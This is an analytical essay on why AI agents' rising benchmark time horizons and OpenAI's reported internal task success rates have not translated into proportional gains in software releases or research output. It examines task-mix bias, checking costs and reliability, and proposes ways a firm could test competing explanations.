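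The benchmark side of his comparison is uncertain too. It implies an 80% horizon of almost nine hours for OpenAI's model, but the METR chart he reproduces stops at four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Beyond four hours, he relies on a rule of thumb that held for earlier models.

Another reply is that staff give AI different tasks as models improve. OpenAI reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users. If staff gave agents equal numbers of both tasks, the average success rate would be 52%. If they became more ambitious and only a quarter of the tasks were monitoring, the average would drop to 38.5% even if the model stayed the same.

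The bias can also go the other way if staff learn which jobs agents fail at and stop handing them over. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that such choices may explain part of the improvement. But in September, OpenAI had said that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks more often, which would hide some of the progress. Correcting the trend for these changes requires knowing how the mix of tasks changed within each task length.

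OpenAI's success rates also depend on how it counts successes. For its September report, it used an AI classifier to judge outcomes and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If failures are harder to recognise than successes, the published rates are too high. In that report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Naam notes that OpenAI changed its method before the November report, so the two sets of figures shouldn't be plotted as a single trend.

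METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed seems to conflict with Naam's view, and thezvi considers it consistent with what OpenAI and Anthropic report about themselves. But the finding covers only well-specified tasks, and progress on messier work could have been slower. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) is closer to Naam's view. It reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of Google's AI research, although AI has automated parts of it.

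One-off successes can make the gap look even larger. According to One Useful Thing, Epoch found that Claude Opus 4.7, working alone for 14 hours and using $251 of tokens, built software that would take engineers two to 17 weeks. This is consistent with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, because a single success doesn't show how often the model would fail.

### What happens to output

Finishing more tasks doesn't necessarily mean producing more of what a company sells. At one firm, the number of pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) per developer reached 2.09 times its baseline. This doesn't show that the firm made twice as much useful software, because developers using AI may submit smaller changes or ones that need repair later.

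Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's September 2026 account of their work.

Some of this loss is what one would expect even if all the code were good. If coding takes a share f of the work behind a release and becomes s times as fast, the number of releases grows by a factor of

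1 / (1 − f + f/s).

An increase of 180% makes s equal to 2.8, so releases would rise by 30% if coding had taken about 36% of the time. People still have to decide what to build, agree on the design, test the software and deal with users, and faster coding doesn't by itself speed up any of that.

Checking for mistakes can use up more of the time that AI saves on writing code. If developers submit twice as many changes and reviewers work the same hours, each change gets half as much review time. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that need substantial human correction.

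Downloads depend on demand as well as supply. People don't have 30% more time to try new software, so extra releases may mostly compete for the same users. Flat downloads are therefore weak evidence that the new software is bad.

OpenAI's research shows a similar difference between activity and results. Infobae reports that OpenAI's agents ran for 11 times as long per researcher in October as in May. OpenAI doesn't claim that its research went 11 times as fast. In September it explained that research depends on many steps, any of which can delay the rest, and that the steps hardest to automate will take a growing share of researchers' effort. Computing power also limits research. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but available computing had grown so much since 2025 that the increase can't all be due to agents.

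### Three explanations and how to test them

High benchmark scores could coincide with modest gains in output because benchmarks overstate what models can do, because models are too unreliable, or because organisations are slow to adapt. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks overstate ability | Models fail at new, fully described work tasks that resemble test tasks they pass | Models do equally well on both |
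| Reliability is too low | A model's results on the same task vary, and staff lose the time saved to checking | Firms gain little even where checking is quick |
| Organisations adapt slowly | Output keeps rising for months at firms that stay with the same model | Output rises soon after adoption, then stays flat |

Slow adaptation is a better explanation for the small rise in software releases than for OpenAI's success rates. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, partly because companies had to change how they worked. Slow adaptation is a poor explanation for OpenAI's success rates because they measure single tasks, and because by October two-thirds of the company's researchers were running at least four agents at once at busy times.

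GDPval offers some evidence that benchmarks overstate ability. In one experiment, the researchers gave models less background for each task, and their work got worse. An employee missing that background could ask a colleague or look at last year's file. A model that does well only when someone has written everything down lacks part of what the job requires, even if it has the professional knowledge.

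Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that reliability is the main problem with generative AI. How much unreliability costs depends on how long it takes to check the work. Suppose an employee tries the model once, checks the result and does the task themselves if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

r + (1 − p) × t,

where r is the time for checking, p is the model's success rate and t is the time the task takes without AI. For a seven-hour task and a success rate of 47.6%, an hour of checking brings the total to 4.7 hours, a saving of a third. If checking takes three hours, the total is 6.7 hours and the saving almost disappears. The formula assumes that the employee notices every failure, so the real saving would be smaller.

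In an internal OpenAI poll reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. The poll was small, and the respondents work for the company that makes the model. Staff may value agents that fail at more than half of their longer tasks because a researcher can often tell quickly whether an experiment ran. A lawyer, by contrast, may need hours to find an error in a contract.

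A company could test the explanations on its own work. It would pick tasks at random before staff decided which to give to AI, write a full description for half of them, and run the same model several times on each. Comparing the two halves would show how much vague requests affect the results, and the repeated runs would measure reliability. To study adaptation, the company could introduce the model to departments at different, randomly chosen times and follow the work through to finished products. Giving the original tasks to later models would measure a rate of progress that didn't depend on what staff chose to delegate.
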